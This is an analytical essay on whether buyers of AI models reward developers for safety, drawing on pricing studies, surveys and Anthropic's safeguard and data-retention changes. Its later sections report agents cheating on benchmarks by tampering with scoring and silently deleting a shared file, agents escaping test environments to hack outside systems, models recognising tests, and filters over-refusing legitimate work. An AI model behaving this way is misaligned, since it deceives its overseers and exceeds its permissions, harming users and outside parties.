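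The users best placed to leave Claude mostly moved to another Claude model, which is evidence against the view that buyers simply rank models by score and price. The economists infer that Claude differs from its rivals in ways that public benchmarks miss. The difference could be better performance on particular programming tasks, habits users had formed, or trust in the company, and the economists' method can't separate these. The method also assumes that nothing else disturbed the market in the same few weeks, and 20 days is too short to detect a switch that a company plans over a quarter.

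### What the price studies measure

Better models both cost more and attract more use, so a simple comparison makes buyers seem almost indifferent to price. Demirer and colleagues got round this by studying open-weight models, because many cloud companies host the same one at different prices. They compared hosts of the same model on the same day, allowing for lasting differences between hosts and for speed, delay and the length of text each would accept. A host whose price was 10% lower handled about 11% more tokens. This is an elasticity (the percentage change in quantity for each 1% rise in price) of −1.11.

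Part of that response was automatic, because some customers let OpenRouter choose the host and its routing system favours cheap ones. The comparison is also between hosts of the same model, so it doesn't show how many Claude users would switch to Gemini if Gemini's price fell.

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, examines competition between developers using 27 weeks of OpenRouter data, up to February 2026. The prices of individual models rarely changed, so Lisk grouped each developer's models into flagship, balanced and value tiers and tracked the average price users paid in each. The statistical model, a nested logit, put open and closed models in separate groups and allowed closer competition within each group than between them. A 10% price rise cut a product's use by about 7.8%. It raised use of a typical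 competitor in the same group by about 1.3%, and use of a competitor in the other group by less than 0.1%.

If buyers chose mainly on cost, we would expect them to respond more strongly to price. At an elasticity of −0.78, a seller that raised its price would increase its revenue despite losing some sales. But the estimate is fragile, because Lisk had to assume how much demand lay outside OpenRouter, and a different assumption moves the elasticity to −1.10. A tier's average price can also fall because its users shift to cheaper models within it. The gap between open and closed models remained under the other demand assumption, and it suggests that a customer unhappy with Claude's price is more likely to try another closed model than an open one.

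Neither study measures safety. Demirer and colleagues control for technical performance and measure intelligence with an index of benchmark scores. Lisk uses ratings from LM Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Demirer and colleagues took their data from web pages that also list hosts' data-retention policies, but they left those policies out of their demand estimates. If buyers did prefer a careful developer, that preference would be part of the unexplained demand, along with everything else that benchmarks don't capture.

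Price and benchmark scores leave much of buyers' behavior unexplained. Open models cost about 87% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores, yet they accounted for only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may miss real differences in ability, or that users may be put off open models by weaker brand reputation, privacy worries or limited customer support. A safety premium could also explain part of the gap. But xAI's closed models were among those drawing users away from open ones in late 2025, and probably few buyers chose xAI for its reputation for safety.

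Other results fit the view better. In December 2025 the best available model scored above 0.7 on the intelligence index, but nine-tenths of tokens went to models that scored about 0.6 or less. Buyers seem to look for the cheapest model that is good enough for the task. Legal requests went to some of the cheapest models, at an average of $0.16 per million tokens sent, compared with $1.40 for search engine optimisation (getting websites to rank higher in search results). If cautious professions paid more for a cautious supplier, we might expect legal requests to go to more expensive models. The comparison is suggestive at best, because OpenRouter's customers are mostly young software companies, and a company that makes an app for legal questions is a different buyer from a law firm.

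The companies in the Azure records are more established. Slightly more than half used a single model in any given month, and most of the others relied on one for more than 90% of their work. Microsoft did not yet sell Claude on Azure, so the companies were mainly choosing among OpenAI's models. Even so, companies that picked the best model for each task would have spread their use across more models.

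### Coding and the clouds

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited Anthropic's lead over OpenAI largely to its early focus on enterprise customers, and warned that the lead might not last. Much of those customers' demand was for help with programming. By late 2025, programming made up nearly half of the tokens on OpenRouter, and programmers used more capable models on average than any other group. Demirer and colleagues found that Claude 3.5, 3.7, 4 and 4.5 each became programmers' favourite as soon as it came out, until Grok Code Fast 1 replaced Claude as the favourite.

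Anthropic began selling its own programming tool, Claude Code, in mid-2025. According to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, the tool's revenue reached a rate of $1 billion a year within six months and more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026. Anthropic's total revenue was then running at $14 billion a year, so Claude Code accounted for roughly 18% of it. Programming's share was higher, because programmers also use Claude through other companies' tools. One is Cursor, which built its coding app largely on Anthropic's models, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers*. Cursor, Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had roughly equal shares of the market for AI coding tools, and together held over 70% of it.

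Programming is also work where a supplier's reputation should matter relatively little, because customers can run the code and see whether it passes its tests. However, a security flaw may stay hidden for years.

Claude was also unusually easy to buy. In late 2025, most closed models on OpenRouter came from a single host. Only Google offered Gemini, and only OpenAI and Microsoft offered OpenAI's models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all hosted Claude. Cloud companies charge almost exactly what the developer charges, so the attraction of buying through them is less paperwork. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a company that lets a new supplier hold its data has to notify all its customers and update its contracts. A bank that already keeps its records with Amazon could avoid much of this by using Claude inside Amazon's cloud.

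This account doesn't explain why Anthropic's models were so good at programming. Even if Thompson is right that the company's mission gave it an advantage with researchers, a buyer who could get an equally good model from a careless competitor would have no reason to prefer Claude.

### The backlash over AI bills

In 2026, companies began to look harder at their AI spending. Axios reported in June that an AI consultant's client, the finance chief of a company, had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. In a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies that had invested in AI, 40% reported cost savings of less than 10%. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the worry about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far" on the day Anthropic filed its first paperwork for a share sale. Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, told Axios that some open-source models were just as good and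 cheaper. He described the risk of enterprises switching to cheaper models as "existential and, frankly, escalating".

Customers had been reluctant to commit for long, which left them free to act on such complaints. Kahn reports that in June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted business still to deliver. That was less than the $11.6 billion it earned in the second quarter alone. Michael Levine, the finance chief of Fireblocks, said that "you can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space" because any developer might leap ahead with its next model.

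How many customers switch to cheap models depends on what the work is worth to them. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* describes a pricing model in which users with low-value tasks adopt the cheap open-source alternative and users with high-value tasks stay with premium models. The proprietary developer's best response in the model is to cut prices for those in between. At Anthropic, cheaper new versions and negotiated discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

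Complaints about bills are weaker evidence than cancelled contracts, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing, though more slowly. A company shocked by its total spending on AI might also use Claude less without concluding that another model is better value. But in Axios's report, the executives who talk of leaving weigh Claude's quality against its price, and none of them mentions the developer's safety as a reason to stay.

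### When safeguards cost the customer

Some of Anthropic's precautions made its product worse for paying customers. The most capable models it offered in the summer of 2026, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, are the same underlying model, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Anthropic sold Fable to the public with safeguards, and it lifted some of those safeguards in Mythos but restricted access to it. Fable's safeguards diverted requests flagged as dangerous to a more limited response. Customers complained that this happened too often to legitimate work. They also complained about the cost and about having to share data, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*.

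The data complaint was about the 30-day retention rule that came with Fable 5. Many large customers had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their prompts or answers, under terms known as zero data retention. Anthropic applied the new rule to these customers whether they used Claude directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Consumers noticed no difference, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

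Anthropic's reason was that a skilled attacker can spread an operation over many sessions and accounts. For example, one account might ask how a certain hospital's login page works, a second might ask for a program that tries passwords, and a third might ask how to erase a server's logs. Each request might come from an honest security tester, so a monitoring system that checks them separately and keeps no record will pass all three. It can connect them if it keeps a month of traffic. Anthropic said it needed the data for this purpose and would not train on it without permission.

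Regulated customers generally accepted the reasoning but had trouble working under the rule. Some of them handle privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, which are subject to strict rules about who may see them. They did not want Anthropic employees checking suspicious conversations. Forrester was also concerned that the 30-day window lined up with a White House order on sharing new models with the government, making safety monitoring and possible government access "adjacent concepts". Mowshowitz counts Fable's data rules among the causes of Anthropic's weak third quarter, along with users' dislike of three recent Opus models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra.

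### What Anthropic changed in September 2026

Anthropic responded to these complaints with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It said their safeguards would interrupt medical and biological questions 85% less often, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions per session. On the same day it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a way to monitor how customers use the models without holding their data. Anthropic had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, and its discussions included every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important.

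Under the new system, the record of a company's prompts and answers can stay in the company's own account with Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The company holds the encryption keys, decides who has access and keeps the access log. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or activity that suggests an employee's login has been stolen. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it alerts the company, whose own staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee needs to read the traffic.

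Customers can choose the storage, the keys and the fully automated review separately, and none changes the model's behaviour or price. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* also reports, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing and moving the data. Anthropic's *Covered models* presents the arrangement as an option for organisations whose legal or privacy obligations make the ordinary rule difficult, while the ordinary rule still applies to everyone else.

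Press reports differed on how much Anthropic had conceded. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributed the change to pushback from enterprises, and advised buyers to ask whether "zero retention" covered logs and safety signals as well as prompts. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* stressed that customers must still store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor, and that only the storage location has changed. The Stack's account describes the finished system better, but for the months before that system was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1.

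OpenAI had made a similar change a month earlier, which *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* identifies as Private Safety Processing. Regulated companies that objected to Anthropic's rule therefore had an alternative by August. The order of events fits the view that buyers choose on convenience and capability. Anthropic imposed a precaution, its customers objected, OpenAI offered easier terms and Anthropic followed within weeks. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI's offer caused Anthropic's change, since Anthropic must have been working for some time on a design that involved more than 100 customers.

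### Poor design or too much safety

Defenders of the safety argument can reply that customers were objecting to clumsy engineering. Refusing an innocent request protects nobody, so a developer that eliminates such refusals improves the product without making it less safe.

This is plausible because dangerous questions are rare. Suppose that customers ask a million biology questions and 100 of them are dangerous. A filter that catches 95 of the dangerous ones and wrongly stops 1% of the rest will intervene about 10,100 times, and over 99% of those interventions will block harmless questions. A more accurate filter could cut the total by 85%, to about 1,500, and still catch the same 95. But Anthropic could get the same reduction by making the old filter more lenient, in which case it might catch only 60. To tell which change produced the 85% reduction, we would need to know how many dangerous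 requests got through before and after it. Axios wrote that Anthropic was trying to "dial back some safeguards", which suggests leniency, though better targeting would look much the same to a reporter or a customer.

Customers' demands for fewer refusals and no stored data also conflict. Forrester notes that one stated purpose of keeping data was to reduce false alarms, because a system that sees the whole pattern has less need to stop each doubtful request. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards eases the conflict, since the software can still analyse a long stretch of traffic. The reply is strongest here, because a security chief at Wells Fargo and many of the other companies that Anthropic quotes praised the division of labour and wanted the monitoring to continue under their own control. But Anthropic had made monitoring a condition of access to its best models, so their cooperation may mainly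 reflect how much they wanted the models.

Two features of the settlement still look like concessions on safety. Anthropic had argued that effective detection requires storing data for a meaningful period, but it then let eligible customers store none while they waited, so by its own reasoning it could not watch them as closely. The finished system also sends its warnings to the customer, which works well when an outsider has stolen a bank's credentials but would work badly if the people reading the warnings were the ones misusing the model. That risk may be small among large regulated companies, but the people harmed would be outsiders with no say in the contract.

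A developer loses fewer customers over its safeguards when its closest competitors impose similar ones. OpenAI announced at the time that Astra had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability, and warned that its safeguards might mistakenly slow, pause or stop legitimate work. A customer who left Anthropic to escape false alarms might have run into them again at OpenAI.

### What to expect if safety is incidental

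If buyers choose on capability and cost, a developer's share of new business should rise after it releases a strong model and fall after its competitors do, regardless of news about its conduct. Equally capable and convenient models should sell at about the same price, whoever makes them. Anthropic should lose sales when it withholds a model or adds a safeguard that its rivals lack, and regain some when it releases the model or removes the safeguard. Banks and hospitals should choose a supplier whose terms satisfy their regulators, and readily switch to a less careful developer that offers the same terms and a better model. Routine work should gradually move to open-weight models, even at companies that admire Anthropic.

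The view that buyers choose on capability and cost differs most from the Amodeis' view on what happens after a developer breaks a safety promise. If buyers do choose this way, hardly any would leave as long as the product worked as well as before, and Anthropic's large profits from programmers would give it almost no commercial reason to keep such promises. If customers left Claude after a broken promise for a model that was no better or cheaper, that would be strong evidence against the capability-and-cost view. It would also be strong evidence against it if customers stayed with Claude when a less careful developer offered an equally capable model for less, provided that switching was easy.

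## The case that buyers pay for dependable products but not for protecting outsiders

On a third view of the market, customers care about safety only when it protects them. They reward a developer for dependability because they suffer when a model fails, but they pay little or nothing for the safety of people outside the contract. The banks that wanted to keep Claude's records in their own cloud accounts were protecting themselves, and so were the customers who complained that Fable's filters stopped legitimate work.

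Much of the evidence for the other two views also fits this one. A bank may choose Claude because it seems less likely to leak records, as the Amodeis believe, and later leave for a rival with a weaker biology filter. This view differs in what it predicts about lapses. A developer that exposed its customers' files should lose many customers, but one whose model helped a stranger plan an attack should keep nearly all of them, unless courts or regulators made customers share the cost.

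### How customers' accident costs reach the developer

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms. In its example, travel agencies use a chatbot to deal with the public. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses goodwill or pays a penalty, and the provider loses nothing directly. The provider still has a reason to prevent such errors, because agencies will pay more for a model that makes fewer of them.

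The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to do, which Tsoy measures as a number of training examples, n. Each agency then negotiates its fee with the provider separately. Next, each agency decides whether to add safety training of its own, and finally the agencies choose how much to sell. Tsoy solves the game backwards from the last step because each player's decision depends on what it expects the others to do later.

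An agency's cost per sale is

a + b/n^β.

The term a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, including any accidents that training cannot prevent. The second term is the accident cost that training can reduce, and β sets how quickly it falls as n grows. If b is $1 and β is 0.5, this term adds 10 cents to each sale with 100 examples, 5 cents with 400 and 1 cent with 10,000. Tsoy takes this shape from scaling laws, the regular patterns in how models' errors shrink as their training data grows. In the full model, n is the number of the agency's own examples plus a discounted number of the provider's, because the agency's own records suit its business better.

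The fee divides the agency's gain from using the model between the agency and the provider. That gain is the agency's profit with the model minus its profit if it alone went without. The provider's share depends on its bargaining power and on how it charges. A metered fee, charged per token, raises the agency's cost of each sale and loses it business to competitors, so each dollar the provider collects costs the agency more than a dollar. The provider therefore earns less from the deal, and invests less in safety, with metered fees, which dominate the real market, than it would with a flat subscription.

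Suppose that ten agencies use the model, every training example costs $1, and each agency wants as much protection as 8 examples of its own would give. Suppose also that n of the provider's examples protect each agency as much as √n of its own. If the provider buys 25 examples, each agency needs 5 fewer, so the industry spends $25 to save $50. Buying 25 is best for the industry as a whole. But a provider that captures only half of the agencies' savings will stop at about 6 examples, and the industry will spend about $6 more for the same protection. Together, the agencies would gladly pay for the missing examples, but each negotiates alone, after the provider has finished training.

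In this example the provider's underinvestment wastes money without making the chatbots more dangerous, because the agencies make up the shortfall. Underinvestment does reduce safety when the provider should have trained the model beyond the point where the agencies would stop adding examples. That is more likely when a provider has many customers, as large developers do, because one round of training serves them all. Competition, by contrast, usually leads each agency to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because an agency with lower costs also takes sales from its competitors.

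The provider in this model has no reputation and doesn't need one, because the agencies know how much safety training it has done. Customers that can measure dependability will pay for it regardless of who supplies it. A higher price for a dependable AI model is therefore evidence of a premium for a safety reputation only if customers rely on the developer's name for something they can't measure.

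The formula also counts only the harm the agency bears through lost business or penalties. In an appendix, Tsoy adds harm to consumers that no penalty covers. This changes how much safety would be best for society, but not how much anyone buys. If an accident costs the agency $1 and other people $9, the agency trains its chatbot as if the accident cost $1 in total. With β at 0.5, an agency that had to pay the full $10 would want about 4.6 times as much training, provided the extra liability was too small to affect its sales much. If the provider had to pay part of the agencies' existing liability, only its fee would change, because it would pass the cost on.

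Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more data. Agencies can count such errors and estimate what each one costs them, but they could not do this for a disaster that has never happened.

### Harm that no customer pays for

An externality is a cost that a transaction imposes on people outside it. Buyers and sellers who ignore such costs will cause too much harm, and competition does not correct this, because a seller that spends money to protect outsiders has to charge its customers for it.

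Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) applies the idea to developers racing to build a dangerous technology. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of the total performance. A disaster cancels the prize and causes each developer a loss of its own, but developers ignore everyone else's losses. In the basic version, any developer can cause the disaster, so one that spends heavily on safety still depends on its competitors being careful.

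A disaster could cause far larger losses for the public than for a developer's shareholders. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion and a disaster would do $10 trillion of damage. A precaution that cuts the chance of the disaster from 2% to 1% is worth $100 billion to the world. It is worth at most $5 billion to the shareholders, because they can't lose more than the company is worth. They would approve the precaution at a cost of $4 billion and reject it at $6 billion. The market therefore gives the developer some reason to be careful, but that reason stops growing once the damage exceeds the company's value.

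Jensen and colleagues use "safety tax" to mean the extra cost of deploying a safe system instead of an equivalent unsafe one. They expect this tax to be small or absent where the market considers only safe systems good, and give driverless cars as an example. A crash injures passengers as well as pedestrians, so a buyer who cares only about passengers will still pay for brakes that protect both. But a customer who wants a chatbot's help designing a pathogen has no reason to pay for safeguards that prevent it from helping.

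The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by over 30 countries, found that most efforts to manage AI risks remain voluntary. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI improves rapidly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Customers have the same problem. Somebody has to want a voluntary precaution enough to pay for it, and customers who might have wanted it may not learn of the danger until years after signing the contract.

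### Polluters and firms that misled investors

Other industries offer some evidence on whether markets punish firms for harming outsiders. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) studied firms that broke environmental laws. According to the investment company Mirova's summary of the same title, they collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and measured the unusual movement in each firm's share price over the two days around the first press report. Shares fell by an average of 1.69% when the press first reported an allegation and 1.58% when it first reported formal charges.

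They then compared these losses with the legal penalties, which they could document for 148 cases. If polluters were also losing customers, their shares should have lost more value than the penalties could explain. The penalties averaged 2.26% of a firm's market value, but the share losses averaged only 0.62%. When the economists excluded cases that the press first reported at settlement, penalties left about a fifth of the loss unexplained. That remainder might reflect damage to reputation, but it was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

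Those data end before social media and most sustainable investing. But *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the study on more recent cases and again found no significant reputational penalty on average. Share prices fell by less than in the earlier period.

Firms that deceive investors fare very differently. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, measured how much value firms lost when investors discovered that their accounts had been false. They subtracted the legal penalties and the amount by which the false accounts had inflated the share price. They attribute the remainder to lost reputation. It was 66.6% of the total loss and over 7.5 times the legal penalties.

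The usual explanation is that victims of fraud do business with the firm and can change their terms, whereas people who live downstream of a factory may buy nothing from it. The comparison supports the third view, but less clearly than it first appears to. False accounts may also reveal that a business is weak or badly run, so some of the 67 cents may reflect lower expected profits rather than lost trust. Polluters also paid penalties through the courts and regulators. An AI developer whose liability is still unsettled might face neither legal nor reputational penalties.

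It is also unclear whether a broken AI safety promise is more like defrauding customers or harming outsiders. If Anthropic had faked its safety tests, a customer who found out might not care about the people it had endangered, but might still wonder whether it was also breaking a promise not to train on customers' data. The company could then be penalized as if it had defrauded its customers, even though the victims were outsiders. But a developer that publishes a weaker policy and follows it has not lied, so customers have no new reason to doubt its other promises. Customers' distrust of dishonest companies may therefore protect outsiders when a developer secretly breaks its safety promises and is found out, but not when it openly weakens them.

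### Care that buyers cannot judge

A credence good is a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Protection against catastrophe comes close to being one. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe and a careless one has a 2% chance. The careful developer has about a 95% chance of going five years without a catastrophe, and the careless one has about a 90% chance. A customer who began with no idea which kind it had chosen would, after five years without a catastrophe, be only 51% confident that it had chosen the careful one. Because a careless developer is so unlikely to be found out, Klein and Leffler's argument requires an enormous profit margin.

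Buyers can sometimes rely on an inspector instead. Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years before January 1998, when it introduced cards showing each restaurant's hygiene grade. Many cities in the county required restaurants to display the cards in their windows. The county acted quickly after a television report showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, so restaurants had little time to prepare. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) combined inspection records and sales tax data for 13,544 restaurants with hospital records from across California.

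Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than they would have with a B. The cards also raised inspection scores by about 5%. Jin and Leslie recognised that inspectors might have become more lenient, but thought this could not be the full explanation because the cards seemed to cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%.

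That last result disappeared when Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) used better data and methods in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before grading began, so illness was likely to fall afterwards anyway. Neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent benefit.

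The revenue result still suggests that customers respond to quality once they can see it. But without the hospital result, it is much less certain that kitchens became safer. Restaurants might have learned to earn better grades, or inspectors might have started awarding them more readily, with little change in the food. AI developers could likewise raise their published safety scores without making their products much safer. The analogy is also limited because poor hygiene harms the diners themselves. The study doesn't show whether they would have paid 5% more to restaurants that protected outsiders, for example by disposing of waste safely.

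### What outsiders can now see

On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests that AI buyers can consult. It covers 17 benchmarks and keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, including by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary to finish the job. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that this benchmark uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one test, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

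InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven of 20 places. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
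| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A buyer who had relied on Anthropic's reputation would have avoided the worst agents but missed the best one, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its lead over Fable 5.2 could come from a single scenario, because the score is an average over 25 scenarios and a model that always cheated in one and never in the other 24 would score 4%. The gap between either model and Grok is too large for one scenario to explain.

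An earlier test ranked the two companies the other way round. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published findings on cheating during its cybersecurity evaluations. AISI used an automated monitor to read each model's reasoning and actions, and it treats the results as minimum estimates because the monitor may miss cases. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 7.8% and 9.1% of runs, while the rates for three OpenAI models were between 11.4% and 14.1%. The two studies used different tasks and models, so OpenAI may have improved since July, or its agents may cheat less on office work than on hacking exercises.

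A buyer learns very little about whether a model cheats from knowing that Google made it, since one Google model cheated in 8% of runs and another in nearly 63%. Developers sell several models at once and replace them every few months. For anything a tracker measures, a buyer would do better to look up the particular model than to rely on the company's reputation.

An agent's cheating is mainly a dependability problem, but Gray Swan also tests protections that benefit outsiders. Two of its benchmarks estimate the chance that a single attempt will get past a model's safeguards and obtain help with chemical or biological weapons. For chemical weapons, the figure was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Buyers can now compare developers on at least one kind of harm to outsiders, but the tracker is too new to tell from spending data whether this affects their choices.

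Published scores also have a problem that hygiene inspections did not. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to learn to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testing could miss a dangerous capability. A model could still recognise a test even if the questions were kept private to stop developers from training on them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

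Developers keep some of the most important evidence private, though Anthropic has shown part of it to a few outsiders. It gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, an unredacted copy of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR published reviews of the report in March 2026 (METR, 2026). Few purchasing departments could check the reasoning in the wider risk report that Anthropic published in August. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes it as a 186-page document covering misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

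METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low in July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples withheld from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A customer who had read everything Anthropic published would therefore have overestimated its precautions.

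Anthropic has since given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks, and says that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors in November. It can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

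These arrangements make hidden lapses more likely to come to light, but they do little to help a buyer choose a supplier. Restaurant customers could compare an A in one window with a B in the next because the same inspectors had graded both on one scale. METR's review is a long argument about one company, Anthropic. Unless the evaluators publish comparable findings about several developers, a cautious customer will learn that Anthropic's assurances are weak but not whether other developers' are stronger.

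### Whether paying for dependability protects everyone else

Defenders of the Amodeis' view can reply that the same researchers and methods make a model dependable and keep it from harming other people, so customers don't need to care about outsiders. The best evidence for this comes from AI agents that cheated. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Claude models also broke into outside systems during tests that year. A customer who pays for an agent that stays within its permissions is paying for behavior that would have protected Hugging Face.

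The overlap may extend to more serious dangers. InternetUA also cites an Anthropic study from August, which found that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) likewise quotes the view that minor cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. If that is right, every customer who demands an honest coding agent is helping to pay for research into preventing much worse outcomes.

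But customers base how much they spend on this research on their own losses. In Tsoy's model, the agency that bore a tenth of the harm wanted less than a quarter as much training as it would have wanted if it had borne all the harm. Outsiders benefited from the training the agency bought, but nobody bought more to protect them. Customers also won't pay for research until it looks useful, and according to Dario Amodei, interpretability didn't look useful for years.

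Some measures that protect outsiders hardly make a product more dependable. An agent that faithfully does what its user asks is ideal for an honest company, but dangerous if the user is a terrorist. A developer's managers may still choose to spend some of the profits from dependable products on keeping weapons knowledge from terrorists, but a competitor could copy only the methods that customers value and have lower costs.

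Even where the methods overlap, the benefit to outsiders doesn't depend on a reputation for safety. Any developer that wants to sell reliable agents has a reason to stop them from cheating, and OpenAI's score suggests it has done so at least as well as Anthropic.

Gray Swan's data could help test how much the two kinds of safety have in common. If they share most of their methods, the models that cheat least should also be the hardest to misuse. GPT-6.2 Astra does better than Gemini 4 Neon on both, which fits, but two models are too few to show much, and a developer that cared about both would do well on both even if the methods had nothing in common. A better test would be to follow a developer that improved its agents' honesty without working on misuse, and see whether it was also harder to get weapons advice from its next model.

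## What buyers say and where they spend

Executives who buy AI often say that security and safety matter to them, but their spending seems to follow model quality more closely. Published measures of that spending differ widely, however.

### Why companies say they change models

The survey result that best supports the Amodeis comes from Menlo Ventures' 2024 report on enterprise AI, which Willison (2024) quotes. When organisations moved to a new language model, 46% gave "security and safety considerations" as a motive, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% expanded capabilities.

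The order of that list depends heavily on how Menlo grouped the answers. It combined security and safety but split capability into performance and expanded capabilities. If respondents chose those two independently, about 66% chose at least one, which would make capability the most common motive by a wide margin. The true figure could be between 42% and 83%, depending on how many respondents chose both. The four-point gap between safety and performance is also too small to rely on. Menlo would have needed roughly 1,200 respondents to distinguish it from chance, and none of its later surveys reached 500. The percentages add up to 173, so many organisations gave more than one reason, and we can't tell which was decisive.

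In the same passage, Menlo attributed Anthropic's own gains to the quality of its model. Anthropic's share of the enterprise market had doubled from 12% to 24% as some companies switched from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had become the best model available.

Menlo's two reports in 2025 also gave capability as the reason for buyers' choices. Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical leaders between June 30 and July 10, some at startups and some at companies with at least 5,000 employees, and concluded that buyers switched models for performance, not price. Two-thirds had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier in the previous year. Only 11% had changed supplier, so the survey's evidence on why customers leave a developer comes from about 17 people.

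*2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, December 2025) reported Menlo Ventures' survey of 495 US decision-makers. It attributed Anthropic's rise to programming, estimating the company's share of that market at 54%. It mentioned explainability and governance mainly as things that would "go mainstream" in 2026. By November 2026, Menlo was using the phrase "money follows capability" to sum up the market.

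Buyers in other surveys rank privacy and security highly. Futurum's *AI Expertise Beats Price* (2025) reports what 876 decision-makers looked for in an AI vendor. The most common answers were AI expertise and experience (52%), data handling and privacy controls (51%) and price (45%). Only 17% chose expertise in regulatory compliance, which is surprisingly low if regulated buyers prefer cautious suppliers to satisfy their regulators. However, Futurum asked about AI vendors in general, and a bank may leave compliance to its own lawyers.

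*Harnessing Enterprise Value* (Fu, McIlwain and Ramaswami, 2026) reports a survey of 150 senior decision-makers, conducted for the venture capital firm Madrona, that asked why trials of AI products fail. Difficulty connecting the product to existing systems ranked first, security and compliance second, and "Didn't work as promised" sixth.

Andreessen Horowitz, another venture capital firm, surveyed 100 executives at some of the world's 2,000 largest public companies. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, report that, to the investors' surprise, more than a third of those companies preferred closed models, partly because of data security. About 80% were comfortable using a model on the developer's servers, up from about 40% in March 2024. Wang and colleagues see this as growing trust in developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.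 But if trust in both has grown, neither has gained an advantage over the other. Trust also helped established software companies. When they could, 65% of the surveyed companies preferred to buy from them, and gave trust as one of their reasons.

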